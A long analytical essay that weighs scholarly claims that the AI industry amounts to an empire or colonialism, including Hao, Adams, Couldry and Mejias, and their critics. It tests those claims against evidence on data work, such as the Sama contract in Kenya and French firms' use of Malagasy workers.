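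In a later conference paper, *AI Abolition as Decolonial Rupture in AI Empire*, Tacheva, Appedu and colleagues (2025) clarify that abolition "is not about rejecting technology altogether". They look for models in earlier projects such as Cybersyn, the socialist Chilean government's computer system for managing the economy, and a Bulgarian greenhouse for growing plants in space, as well as in Indigenous computing projects and Brazilian platform cooperatives. These cases show that people outside Silicon Valley have built technology under other forms of ownership, but not that regulating today's companies would fail.

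### Hao's empires of AI

Hao, an engineer by training, has reported on AI since 2018 and on OpenAI since 2019. She planned a book about parallels between the industry and colonialism, then decided that she could tell the story only through OpenAI, whose choices had set the industry's direction. The book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), a podcast interview with her. About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI staff, though the chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to speak to her. These interviews are much stronger evidence of how a company made its decisions than anything in *AI Empire*.

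Readers disagree on how literally to take the title. The Whiting Foundation's profile page, *Karen Hao*, reprints the passage in which she says "only one metaphor" captures what the leading AI companies are. *How Do We Escape Today's AI?* (2025), an Independent Social Research Foundation review, takes the word literally, citing the subtitle *Inside the Reckless Race for Total Domination*. The subtitle is weak evidence, since another edition has a different one. Hao's own statements support both readings. In *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'* (Kuo, 2025), an interview in The Diplomat, she said that the companies "check off all the features of empires" and listed five. In January 2026 she told Jessica Washington of The Intercept that the book concentrates on four. The lists differ mostly in how they count the features, because the shorter one treats rivalry with an evil empire as part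 of the mission.

The first parallel is that the companies claim resources that are not theirs. Hao's examples are writers' work and private material such as family photographs on Flickr, whose owners never imagined that the pictures would be used to train an image generator. She also counts land, energy and water, though she has corrected the book's most striking water comparison.

The second is that they exploit labour. Data workers in Kenya and Venezuela earn very little, and OpenAI's stated goal is to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hao therefore charges the industry with underpaying some workers to replace many others. She told Hendrix that only ideology explains why OpenAI's researchers receive million-dollar packages while a Kenyan data worker gets about $2 an hour. An economist would attribute the gap to scarce skills and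 low local wages. Hao could reply that colonial rule helped make those wages low, but that would attribute the gap more to history and the labour market and less to the company's beliefs.

Her third parallel is control over knowledge. AI researchers have moved from universities to companies over the past decade, and she told Washington that most now work for the industry or depend on its money. A field funded mainly by one industry may well neglect questions that its funders dislike. Hao's further claim that companies actively censor any research with inconvenient results is too strong, because OpenAI itself reported DALL-E 2's bias towards Western concepts, and two of *Decolonial AI*'s three authors worked at Google's DeepMind.

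The fourth parallel is the mission. European empires said that they were bringing civilisation, and AI companies promise to end poverty and cure disease. Both also need a villain, which for OpenAI was first Google. Hao says that Silicon Valley now mostly names China. She calls belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) a quasi-religion with two factions. "Boomers" expect AGI to bring utopia and "doomers" expect it to devastate humanity, but both conclude that their own side must control it.

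Hao told Kuo that neither faction has any evidence. Reviewing the book in *Too early to tell*, Dessewffy objects that it leaves little room for optimism that comes from working with the technology and watching it improve. The progress of AI models since 2025 has strengthened this objection. Hao's point about how such beliefs are used can still stand. In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, which warned of dangers from future models. Hao thinks these warnings drew Washington's attention away from copyright, labour and the environment. She may be right about their effect, but the warnings could be true even if they suited the companies.

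The mission also explains why Hao's thesis changed. Hao first thought of the whole industry as one empire, but the book treats each company as its own empire, because rivalry is part of how empires justify themselves. Britain claimed to be better than the Dutch, and France better than Britain. Similarly, OpenAI presented itself as the non-profit alternative to Google, then set off a race by building ever larger models. Altman has since spoken of 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, at a cost of $10 trillion. They would need about 45 times as much power as New York City, whose average demand Hao puts at 5.5 gigawatts.

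Hao sees the United States as an empire too, allied with its companies, and compares this alliance with the British East India Company. As she told Hendrix, the company began by trading, used its economic weight to gain political control of India, and then gave way to direct rule by the British state. She sees the early steps of the same process in OpenAI's offers to build data centres and start-up industries for foreign governments. This is her most useful comparison because it predicts a sequence of events that can be looked for. The hard step would be moving from trade to political control, because an AI company would have to do it solely through other countries' dependence on it, without the private army that the East India Company used.

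Dessewffy accepts much of Hao's reporting but questions its account of causes. The AI industry uses and sometimes deepens inequality that already existed. Venezuelans took up data work because their economy had collapsed. The work was exploitative in some ways, but it also kept people alive. Dessewffy argues that judging the companies' own contribution requires asking what alternatives the workers had.

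### Countries described as "data rich"

In *Data Rich*, her interview for the AI Now Institute, Hao (2026) says that government officials in poorer countries want to influence how AI develops. Their countries lack capital, so the easiest things to offer are their people, minerals and citizens' data, and calling a country "data rich" makes this sound like a strength. Hao sympathises with the officials. She thinks they have little else to offer because colonialism held back their economies. But she expects the bargain to give richer countries still more power over the terms.

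Her model is Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station whose leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, appeared in her 2022 series. They call data "the last frontier of colonization" and say that outsiders, who took Māori land and tried to sell it back, are now doing the same with data. The station wanted to transcribe decades of recordings so that learners could hear older speakers. Few people had both the fluency and the time to do this, so the station built its own speech recognition tool. It consulted the community throughout and decided never to give the data to large technology companies. Hao would like every country except the United States and China to start from its own problems, as the station did, and to build small, specialised models. She also cites Climate Change AI, a non-profit that has documented uses such as balancing electricity grids.

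A speech recogniser or a grid model can work without a giant data centre, so the proposal is practical for many purposes. It is less useful to a ministry or a student who wants a general assistant. It is also in tension with the book's argument that large models speed up the loss of languages by giving speakers of languages with little text online a growing reason to switch to English. A community that withholds its data keeps control of it but leaves the large models as weak in its language as before. Te Hiku could accept that because it had its own tool.

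*Data Rich* and *AI Empire* disagree about which parts of AI can be saved. Hao thinks AI is useful when the people it serves control it. She also wants artists, workers and towns with data centres to press the existing companies for better terms, but Tacheva and Ramasubramanian would call many of those improvements cosmetic.

### Adams and the gap between countries

Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, opens her first chapter at Davos in January 2016, where Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Cyril Ramaphosa, then South Africa's deputy president, was in the audience. After he became president in 2018, he called for a commission to plan the country's response, hoping for inclusive growth. Adams reports that South Africa's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when incomes are equal to 1 when one person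 has all the income, has risen since then.

The story shows how leaders in poorer countries came under pressure to adopt an agenda that others had set. The Gini figure adds little, because many things affected South African incomes in those years. It also measures inequality within a country, whereas the book is mainly about inequality between countries.

*AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (Adams, 2024), an article in Foreign Policy, makes the economic case more directly. In 2017 the consulting firm PwC forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. China, North America and Europe, which then produced roughly two-thirds of world output, would get 84% of the gain. Latin America would get 3%, and Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets 8% between them. The forecast therefore implies a wider gap between the first three regions and the rest. McKinsey later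 expected generative AI to add up to $4.4 trillion a year, with the largest gains in high technology, banking and retail and the smallest in agriculture, Africa's largest sector. Adams admits that the agricultural estimate was early, and mentions a Tanzanian project to advise farmers on crop diseases and prices.

These are forecasts by consultants, and PwC's predates ChatGPT. The obstacles to adoption that Adams lists are better evidence. Only about a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and developers there often have to retrain English-language models on local data before the models are useful.

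Adams also warns that AI could bring outsourced work back to rich countries once machines cost less than workers abroad. This concern is nearly the opposite of the complaint about cheap data labour, since a Kenyan call-centre worker who loses her job to software is harmed because a foreign company stops buying her labour. A poor country can also fall behind while its economy grows, if others grow faster. Extractivism, where value leaves a place, therefore covers only some of what Adams describes.

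EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), the University of Cape Town group's account of the book launch, reports why Adams calls the gap an empire. Adams argues that European colonialism deliberately made an unequal world and that AI extends its habits of extraction, dependency and classification. In Adams's view, control now works through data and computing power and no longer needs territory, but states and private companies still exercise it together, as they did in the colonial period. During the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Adams told France 24 that this empire differs from the old European ones because its two powers are the United States and China.

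Her remedies are the most conventional of the three. She wants African governments to help local innovators and reduce the power of large technology companies, and she praised a fund for AI development in Africa that Canadian and British public bodies support. Under Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's definition, such Western funding would be suspect from the start.

### Three claims under one word

The differences would show if OpenAI went bankrupt and its customers moved to other suppliers. For Hao, one empire would have fallen, though its rivals might grow. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian would see no important change, because the network they describe has no centre. Adams would want to know whether the new suppliers were any more African than OpenAI. If a Nigerian company then built the world's best model with badly paid Nigerian data workers, the gap Adams describes would narrow, but Hao's complaint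 about labour would still apply.

| | Tacheva and Ramasubramanian | Hao | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the empire is | A worldwide network with no centre | Each leading AI company, with the US state as an ally | An unequal order between countries |
| Place of China | One part of the network | The "evil empire" that companies invoke | One of two dominant powers |
| Remedy | Uproot the system and build technology from below | Public pressure and small, community-run models | Government policy, local innovation and fairer global rules |
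| Evidence it needs | Proof that the harms share causes and sustain one another | Records of what companies decided and whom they controlled | Figures on income and AI use by country over time |

To support the network claim, researchers would have to trace money, staff, datasets or methods from one part of the network to another and show, for instance, that data work in Nairobi and surveillance in Xinjiang help sustain each other. Listing more harms would not show this. Supporting Hao's claim requires contracts, internal documents and witnesses, which investigative reporting can supply. It also requires a comparison with other multinational companies, since a clothing brand, too, may pay little abroad, lobby at home and talk about its mission. Adams's claim could be true even if every AI company behaved well. To test it, economists would have to estimate how incomes in rich and poor countries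 would have developed without AI.

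## Is the framing precise enough to test?

Whether the AI industry is an empire or a form of colonialism depends partly on what those words mean, so reporting on OpenAI's decisions and data on incomes in Kenya or Brazil can't settle the question alone. Historians and philosophers have objected to how critics use the two words, and so have scholars who share most of the critics' concerns about technology companies.

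### How real empires worked

Slobodian, who teaches international history at Boston University, accepts in The Ideas Letter that talk of empire improved on earlier criticism of technology companies. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, critics described the companies mainly as manipulators of minds and compared users to pigeons in a behaviourist's experiment. The language of empire brought power, land and energy back into the discussion. But he calls it a "rhetoric of shock" and thinks it often relies on an oversimplified picture of the past, in which colonisers plunder at gunpoint and leave only poverty and death behind.

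Empires needed local helpers, as Burbank and Cooper also stress, and many of the helpers benefited. Slobodian calls them compradors. Some found the goods that the colonisers wanted, and others governed on the colonisers' behalf. Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens who translated for the conquerors because they feared something worse, but in Slobodian's account, colonialism worked by co-opting local people from beginning to end.

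Colonial trade was also an exchange, although a very unequal one. The silver mine at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, mattered to Spain chiefly because China wanted silver and little else from Europe. Users of digital services get something in return too. Couldry and Mejias write of a "myth of convenience", but Slobodian thinks the pleasure of streaming a film or skipping a long shopping trip is partly real. He asks what critics will do if people do not want to be liberated.

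Slobodian's most original point is that people whose data technology companies collect also share in those companies' profits. More than half of Americans have money in the stock market, either directly or through pensions and other funds, and technology companies make up a large part of that market. He struggles to find a parallel in the history of empires. He suggests that these users are less like "digital natives" than creoles, who belonged partly to the colonising side and partly to the colonised.

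Critics could use much of this history to make a better comparison than their current one. If empires ruled through compradors, researchers can look for compradors in AI. Plausible candidates include officials who sign a country up to one supplier's software and the Malagasy team leaders who earn many times as much as the data workers under them. The point about exchange also weakens Slobodian's point about pleasure, because if colonised people often got goods they wanted, people's enjoyment of a free chatbot is no evidence against a colonial relationship.

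The pension argument is harder to answer, but it applies only to some versions of the theory. It weakens the claim that everyone is colonised, because an Ohio teacher whose retirement fund holds Microsoft shares is hard to describe as a colonial subject. It doesn't apply to a Kenyan data worker with no such fund. Kwet and Adams write about relations between countries, so they can accept the argument without revising their theories.

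Slobodian grants that the word "empire" can mobilise people, for instance against algorithmic discrimination or a polluting data centre. He sees little harm in the label but thinks it adds little to the analysis. It may do more harm than he allows, because calling something an empire suggests a particular remedy. Nation-states usually replaced empires, and China has the most complete digital version of that remedy. Its firewall helped Baidu and WeChat replace American services and helped the government censor its citizens.

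Couldry and Mejias saw this danger. They and Juan Ortiz Freuler set up a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the states that sided with neither bloc in the Cold War. Couldry and Mejias think "technological sovereignty" practised as nationalism can be as great a threat as data colonialism, and they give Russia and Iran as examples. The movement favours boycotts, taxes on large technology companies and returning data to the people it came from. Slobodian also wants a non-aligned movement, but one made up of governments. He counts Brazil's legal action against Elon Musk's X as a step towards it.

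### Metaphor or literal description

Mollema (2024) wrote a master's thesis at Utrecht University on what people mean by "AI colonialism". They could mean it literally, that building or using AI involves committing the injustices that make something colonialism. They could mean it as a metaphor, or they could be deliberately revising an old concept or introducing a new one, which philosophers call conceptual engineering.

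To choose among these readings, Mollema divides the definition of colonialism into a core and a periphery. The core is the "institutional dehumanizing subversion of self-determination". The periphery is exploitation, the taking of land, cultural imposition and violence, which usually accompany colonialism but do not define it. Mollema finds six grounds on which writers connect AI with colonialism: extractivism, exploitation, objectification, cultural imposition, epistemic violence (damage to people's own ways of knowing) and racialization. Most of these resemble the peripheral features. Objectification is close to the "dehumanizing" part of the core, but a company can treat people as objects without taking away their self-government. Mollema concludes that the literal reading is false.

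The thesis nonetheless defends the phrase as a conceptual metaphor, a way of understanding one subject through the structure of another. Mollema thinks the metaphor succeeds because it is "inference preserving", meaning that conclusions about colonialism still hold when applied to AI. Some clearly do. Colonies exported cotton and bought back cloth, which raises the useful question of where the profitable stage of AI production takes place. But other conclusions don't carry over. Colonial officials could go home at independence, whereas a country that cut itself off from American models would lose a service that its hospitals and students might want to keep. The metaphor is useful for finding questions, but each answer needs separate evidence.

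Mollema's own work shows how much depends on the definition of colonialism. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024), an article from earlier the same year as the thesis, places the injustices of AI "in continuity with historical colonialism". It defines colonialism as domination, cultural imposition and exploitation, and treats the loss of self-determination as only one aspect of domination. The thesis makes that loss the essential element, so the literal claim fails, even though the AI industry had hardly changed between the two texts.

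Couldry and Mejias reject any definition of colonialism that would exclude data. The media scholars Segura and Waisbord, who see no brutal violence in data collection, would call it "data extractivism" rather than colonialism. Couldry and Mejias treat violence as only one of colonialism's methods. They see its core as a vision of the world's resources that lets a few people claim them as if by universal right.

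The definition is coherent, but it doesn't clearly separate colonialism from other kinds of dispossession. English landowners enclosed common land with Parliament's help and justified it as agricultural improvement. Historians usually treat this as part of the rise of capitalism, not as colonialism. Couldry and Mejias could exclude enclosure because they require a "vast global scale". But colonialism would then differ from enclosure mainly in size, and the definition would leave out rule by outsiders, the feature most people associate with colonialism.

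In a chapter of *Resisting Data Colonialism*, Alejandro Mayoral Baños argues in a different way that data colonialism is no metaphor. He goes through Quijano's four areas of colonial control and finds a digital counterpart for each:

- For authority, he points to state surveillance and to the concentration of power in five American companies.
- For the economy, he points to the ownership of cables, servers and data, which intellectual property law protects much as colonial law protected seized land.
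- For gender and sexuality, he argues that mostly white and male developers build their biases into their products.
- For knowledge, he observes that people need many followers, or money, to get a hearing on social media.

These are serious complaints, but the method would work on almost any powerful global industry. Drug companies lobby governments, hold patents, have mostly had male chief executives and rely on Western science. Filling in all four areas therefore shows that an industry has many kinds of power, but not whether that power is colonial. Mayoral Baños also describes data colonialism as a concept that "aims to build awareness" of technology's harms, which is much the same use that Slobodian grants to the word "empire".

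García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reviewed 51 studies and found three incompatible uses of "digital colonialism." Some writers compare extracting data to extracting resources, others describe a new colonial order led by technology companies, and others see digital domination as a continuation of colonial rule. The definitions quoted in the review also differ on whether the exploitation must be intentional and whether it concerns Africa in particular. One is circular because it describes people using digital tools to "colonise" culture. Even so, the two reviewers usually agreed on which texts belonged in the review, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

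García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo would keep "digital colonialism" for the claim that today's practices continue historical colonialism. They would use "data extractivism" for the claim that the two are similar, and "digital coloniality" for the claim that a new order has begun. The last term is puzzling, because "coloniality" normally means what survives from the old order. But the proposal at least makes writers say whether they are claiming a resemblance, a new beginning or a historical cause, and each of those needs different evidence.

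### Whose history the word describes

In *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, Brevini, Fubara-Manuel, Le Ludec and colleagues (2024) criticise Couldry and Mejias on several grounds, though they mostly agree that technology has colonial roots. Irene Fubara-Manuel argues that a broad metaphor hides the violence of actual colonisation. Computerising a border guard's paperwork imposes a system on the guard, but it does not subjugate a people.

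Fubara-Manuel's alternative begins in colonial Bengal, where the British official William Herschel took the handprint of a road contractor, Rajyadhar Kōnāi, in place of a signature on a deed. Herschel later sent the print to Francis Galton, who established the science of fingerprinting. Today the British border authorities demand more data from citizens of former African and South Asian colonies, some of whose parents could once live and work in Britain on colonial passports. Fubara-Manuel calls this a "second-degree extraction" from people whom colonial officials had already treated as things. It also differs from accepting an app's terms of service, because nobody pretends that the traveller has agreed.

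This is a more exact historical claim than data colonialism, because a researcher can follow it through visa rules, archives and databases. It is also much narrower and has little to do with generative AI. The scholar Kate Crawford makes a related charge, that the decolonial approach obscures parts of colonial history. Couldry and Mejias reply that it makes the continuities easier to see. That may be true for readers who had never connected data with empire, but it does not answer Fubara-Manuel's worry that using one word for both Kōnāi's handprint and a Londoner's holiday photographs makes the difference between them harder to see.

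Clément Le Ludec makes a similar point about work. He doubts that a person who posts pictures on Instagram and a Malagasy worker who processes data for 40 hours a week are victims of the same thing. The Instagram user earns advertising money for the platform and usually has the security of living in a rich country. The Malagasy worker is a labour cost to an outsourcing firm and works to survive. Le Ludec prefers the terms "data extractivism" or "digital coloniality", because in Madagascar he sees French-speaking workers and French-owned firms operating within institutions that long predate AI. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo use "data extractivism" in nearly the opposite sense, for parallels with colonialism that have no historical link to it.

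The best defence of the wider term is that data collection does similar harm to poor people in rich countries. Mirca Madianou's theory of "technocolonialism" is about humanitarian agencies that collect data from refugees and others in the Global South. Couldry and Mejias ask what it offers disadvantaged people in the Global North, whose data officials and companies collect in parallel ways. Excluding them from the theory would leave out a similar harm, but including them would put its special connection with the Global South in doubt. The same problem applies to Le Ludec's terms.

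Breadth makes a theory harder to test. Couldry and Mejias rank three theories by the strength of their causal claims. In Kwet's digital colonialism, companies benefit from advantages that earlier imperialism left behind. In technocolonialism, data practices take a special form in places with a colonial past. In data colonialism, the practices are a new colonialism wherever they occur. Researchers could test the first theory by comparing a company's position in former colonies with its position in similar countries that were never colonized. They could test the second by comparing how aid agencies treat people's data in the same two groups of countries. The third has no comparison group, because it predicts extraction everywhere.

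Comparing countries could partly test one claim of the data colonialism theory. Couldry and Mejias expect the worst consequences where data extraction combines with the legacy of historic colonialism. If they are right, people in former colonies should fare worse than people in equally poor countries that were never colonized, such as Nepal. There are few such countries, so the results would be suggestive at best.

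Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, calls the theory "essentialist". He means that it treats colonialism, the data industry and the self as having fixed natures, and so leaves out the material history behind them. China is his main test case. He would rather study datafication, the turning of life into data, as the product of a complicated network, and recommends ethnographic research.

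Couldry and Mejias reply to critics of this kind that a theory should not assume datafication happens in the same way everywhere. But they argue that it can still point out that companies and governments promote datafication almost everywhere with similar arguments, and oppose those arguments in general terms. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to general theories as such, but it is less convincing on China. If a country that European powers exploited can now be a second centre of data colonialism, the theory has to explain how it went from being exploited to exploiting others, and a detailed history would do that better than a definition.

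The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", the habit of treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He thought it also made formerly colonised countries look like passive victims. Andrea Jimenez, who responds to the other contributors in *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, thinks the vagueness of data colonialism helped make the concept popular but also makes it hard to use. Her team worked in Lima, where water records and supplies had favoured richer residents since colonial times. Using the concept would have led to long discussions about exactly what was colonial in the city's data, so the team chose data justice instead and built a platform where residents missing from the official records could add themselves.

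### Objections that apply whatever a company does

A claim is falsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would count against it. Parts of *AI Empire* do badly by this standard. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian write that in AI Empire even giving is "inevitably extractivist", because "social good" projects turn the good they do into something measurable and profitable. A critic who combined three arguments could object to any choice an American company made about offering a medical chatbot to clinics in Malawi. If the company charges, it takes money out of a poor country. If it offers the chatbot for free, it gains data and influence. If it stays away, the gap that worries Adams grows.

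The framing has a similar problem with data. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian object when companies turn people's lives into data, but also when a system fails to recognise some racial and gender groups because its data contains too few of them. Hao objects in her AI Now Institute interview to calling countries "data rich", while Muldoon and Wu object to how few of ImageNet's pictures came from India. A company could apparently be accused of neglecting India if it had few Indian pictures and of plundering the country if it had many.

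These complaints are less contradictory than they look. In medicine, it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent, and also wrong to test a drug only on men and then prescribe it to women. The same patients can suffer both wrongs, and researchers avoid both by recruiting women who agree to take part. The equivalent for AI would be a system that works well for a community and uses data the community has a real say over, such as Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recogniser. If critics accept that such systems avoid the wrong they describe, their claim is falsifiable, because it predicts that the harm shrinks as the people concerned gain control. Hao accepts that Te Hiku's recogniser does. But the claim that giving is "inevitably" extractive rules out an equivalent case from a large company.

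Another reply is that a framework is a guide to where researchers should look, not a hypothesis to be tested. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian offer theirs as "a starting point that invites further development and critique", and expect others to add forms of oppression they missed. Mohamed and colleagues use decolonial theory for foresight, and want it to show where observations depart from existing theories of power in AI, most of which ignore history. The idea of "ethics dumping", for example, suggests checking whether companies try out risky products in countries with weak protection. Records of product trials can then confirm or refute this.

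*Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) applies the same five mechanisms as *AI Empire* to alignment, the work of making a model behave according to chosen values. Companies train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which are values that sound beyond dispute. The paper treats this as colonial because companies choose the values for everyone, start from Western philosophy and assume that a moral theory must be universal to be suitable. The framework was useful here because it produced an objection that many engineers would not have thought of.

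The same paper also criticises Latimer AI, a company that trains its model on "diverse histories and inclusive voice", for still not letting communities bring in their own values. A company could answer this objection by letting them do so, and a researcher could check whether a given model allows it.

Philosophers of science often judge a framework by whether it keeps leading to discoveries or only renames old ones. That is a reasonable standard for Mohamed and colleagues. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian need to meet a stricter one, because their claim that reform must fail is a prediction. If a labour law raised data workers' pay and the gain lasted, it would count against their theory, even if the theory is called a framework.

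Many of the facts that fit the colonial comparison also fit a feudal one. In *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, Jakob Linaa Jensen compares social media with a medieval village, where neighbours watched one another and offenders stood in the pillory. Feudal lords took the peasants' labour and gave some protection in return, much as platforms take data and provide services. Only facts on which the two comparisons differ could show which is right. For instance, the colonial comparison gives reason to expect American or French companies to treat foreigners worse than their own citizens, but the feudal one does not, because feudalism bound people to a local lord.

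The way scholars gather evidence also makes the framing harder to test. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo searched for texts about digital colonialism and left out those that mention it only in passing. Their collection includes critics such as Calzati and Casilli, but a study that examined a foreign data centre and found an ordinary business deal would probably not use the term, so the search would miss it. *Colonial structures in AI* (2026), a review of Latin American literature, deliberately concentrates on how AI reproduces colonial structures and gives less attention to responses from below. Both reviews are good guides to what scholars argue, but they cannot show how often the colonial pattern fails to appear.

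Interviewing people who build AI in formerly colonised countries gives researchers more chances to find evidence against the theory. For a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, Abraham (2025) interviewed AI developers in West Africa about the ethical problems of their work, and combined the results with a literature review to produce a decolonial framework for ethical AI. Researchers can test a design framework by checking whether systems built with it serve their users better than other systems do.

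### Colonial patterns and ordinary business

Couldry and Mejias object that Kwet's theory could be redescribed as "global surveillance capitalism", an economic order in which companies profit from predicting and changing people's behaviour. The same challenge applies to every colonial account of AI, including theirs. A critic can test each one by asking whether replacing "colonial" with "ordinary business" would change any of its predictions.

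In the ordinary explanation, a few companies dominate AI because training a leading model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little, which gives them market power. They also outsource work to places where people with the right skills accept low pay. Neither point involves history or race, and both would apply to a company from any country. The table compares this explanation with the five claims that make up the colonial charge.

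| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | What market power and outsourcing predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies take data | Companies ask or pay for material in rich countries but copy similar material freely in former colonies | Writers and artists everywhere get equally little say, or communities that refuse keep control of their data | Companies copy whatever is cheap and legally safe, and pay owners who can sue |
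| Companies exploit labour | Conditions are worse than in similar local jobs, and clients or governments block unions and better options | Workers earn more than in similar local jobs, can leave freely and move up to better-paid work | Work goes wherever suitable people cost least, including poor parts of rich countries, and moves when wages rise |
| The industry uses up natural resources | Outsiders override local refusals, and little of the value stays | Local people can say no, and those who say yes get a fair share | Companies choose sites for cheap power, land, ore and lenient rules, in rich and poor countries alike |
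| Companies impose one culture | Models push users towards Western norms even where local data is plentiful, and developers ignore complaints | Answers fit local norms once developers add local data, or users' own habits do not change | Quality follows the amount of data and the number of paying customers, so large markets get better service |
| Countries become dependent | A company or its government uses the threat of withdrawal to change a country's policy | Governments regulate, change supplier or run open-weight models without punishment | High prices and switching costs affect all customers, in rich countries too |

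The labour row shows why evidence of harm alone cannot decide the matter. In the University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), a researcher named De Vries says that people discuss Kenyan data work too simply. She wants proper protection, psychological support and stable employment for the workers, but points out that the jobs often bring income where there are few other jobs. An outsourcing explanation predicts this mixture of harm and benefit, but a colonial explanation can also account for it, since many people took colonial jobs because they needed the money. To distinguish the two, we would need to know why the workers have few alternatives and whether anyone with power over them is keeping it that way.

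History makes the explanations even harder to separate. A French company might say that it hires in Madagascar because wages are low and people speak good French. Those are ordinary business reasons, but Malagasy workers speak French because France once ruled Madagascar. The scholar Jan Padios uses the term "colonial recall" for the way call centres in the Philippines, a former American colony, turn the old relationship into something of value to American companies. The market explanation is right about what the companies want, but colonial history helps to explain why they find it in these countries.

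One way to measure the colonial effect is to check whether companies buy more data work from their country's former colonies than from other places with similar wages. If the difference disappears after controlling for shared language, a defender of the industry will say that language was the real reason. A critic will answer that the shared language is itself a result of colonialism, so controlling for it removes part of the effect being measured. Researchers should report the result with and without the language control and explain what each result measures.

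The market explanation, like the colonial one, has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An economist who looks at what companies did and then says they did whatever was most profitable has explained no more than a critic who calls every gift extraction. The version in the table does make such predictions. It would be a poor explanation if companies kept data work in Kenya after equally skilled workers elsewhere had become cheaper, or if they withdrew a profitable service to punish a government for an unrelated policy.

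The two explanations can also both be true. Hao's example, the East India Company, was still a business with market power when it began to collect taxes and govern Bengal. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that makes decisions that a government should make. The dependence row is the nearest to a test for this, and it is the only row that directly applies Nkrumah's standard of outside control over policy.

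## Fieldwork, worker surveys and court cases on data work

Pay is the easiest part of the labour claim to check because payslips record it, but why the workers had so few alternatives is harder to establish.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best-known evidence comes from one project in Kenya. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, often produced violent, sexist and racist text because it had learned from such text on the web. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a detector that would catch this material before users saw it. From November 2021 the company sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen people read and labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

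*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine, reconstructs the project from hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. Some of the passages the workers labelled described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. One man said he had recurring visions of a scene of bestiality he had read. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on whether they met their targets, and the senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2.

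Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference was not all profit. It put take-home pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour but would not say which jobs earned the higher amounts. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI confirmed that the work had contributed to ChatGPT. It said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

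In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project and delivered 1,400 of them, for $787.50. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Most of the text labellers moved to projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

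The payslips and contracts are strong evidence about pay. The evidence of psychological harm is narrower, since it comes from four people who agreed to talk to a reporter, out of about 36. The objection to the cancellation matters as much as the accounts of distress, because a person can find a job harmful and still be worse off without it.

### French companies and Malagasy workers

Workers in Madagascar, which France ruled from the 1890s until 1960, do data work for French AI firms. In the Kenyan case, the former colonial ruler was Britain, but OpenAI and Sama are American. Clément Le Ludec and colleagues began their study in Paris in March 2021 by interviewing 30 founders and employees at 22 French AI firms, and learned that most of the data work went to contractors in Madagascar. They then interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies, first remotely and later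 in the capital, Antananarivo, and sent a questionnaire to 296 data workers.

The researchers described a young and educated workforce in The Conversation in March 2023. Among those who answered the questionnaire, 68% were men, 87% were under 34 and 75% had at least some higher education. Those in formal jobs generally had permanent contracts, but labour law was weaker than in France, unions were weak and many workers did not know their rights. Most earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, while their team leaders, usually also Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much.

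The researchers attribute the low pay partly to the length of the supply chain. American technology companies sell hosting and computing power, French companies sell the finished AI system, Malagasy contractors supply the labour, and each level keeps a share of the money. French clients manage the workers almost directly, through middle managers who look after the clients' interests. Many of these managers are foreigners, which limits the workers' chances of promotion. The formal companies in turn use informal subcontractors when they run short of staff.

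Data work in Madagascar is the most direct evidence of a link between data work and a former colonial power, because France is involved at several points in the chain. The clients are French, and so are many of the owners. Of 48 digital companies in Madagascar's tax-free zones, French entrepreneurs own 26 and Malagasy citizens nine. Most of the workers speak fluent French, a legacy of colonial rule. The arrangement fits the definition of extractivism fairly well, since decisions are made in France and most of the value stays there.

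The study does not show that French companies favour Madagascar because it was a colony. The researchers started with firms in Paris, so they were bound to find French clients, and they did not compare Madagascar with equally cheap countries that have no French colonial past. Starting in Paris did not affect the ownership figures, but these have a different bias. The government created the tax-free zones in 1989 to attract investment, at first for textiles, so the zones will contain more foreign owners than the rest of the economy.

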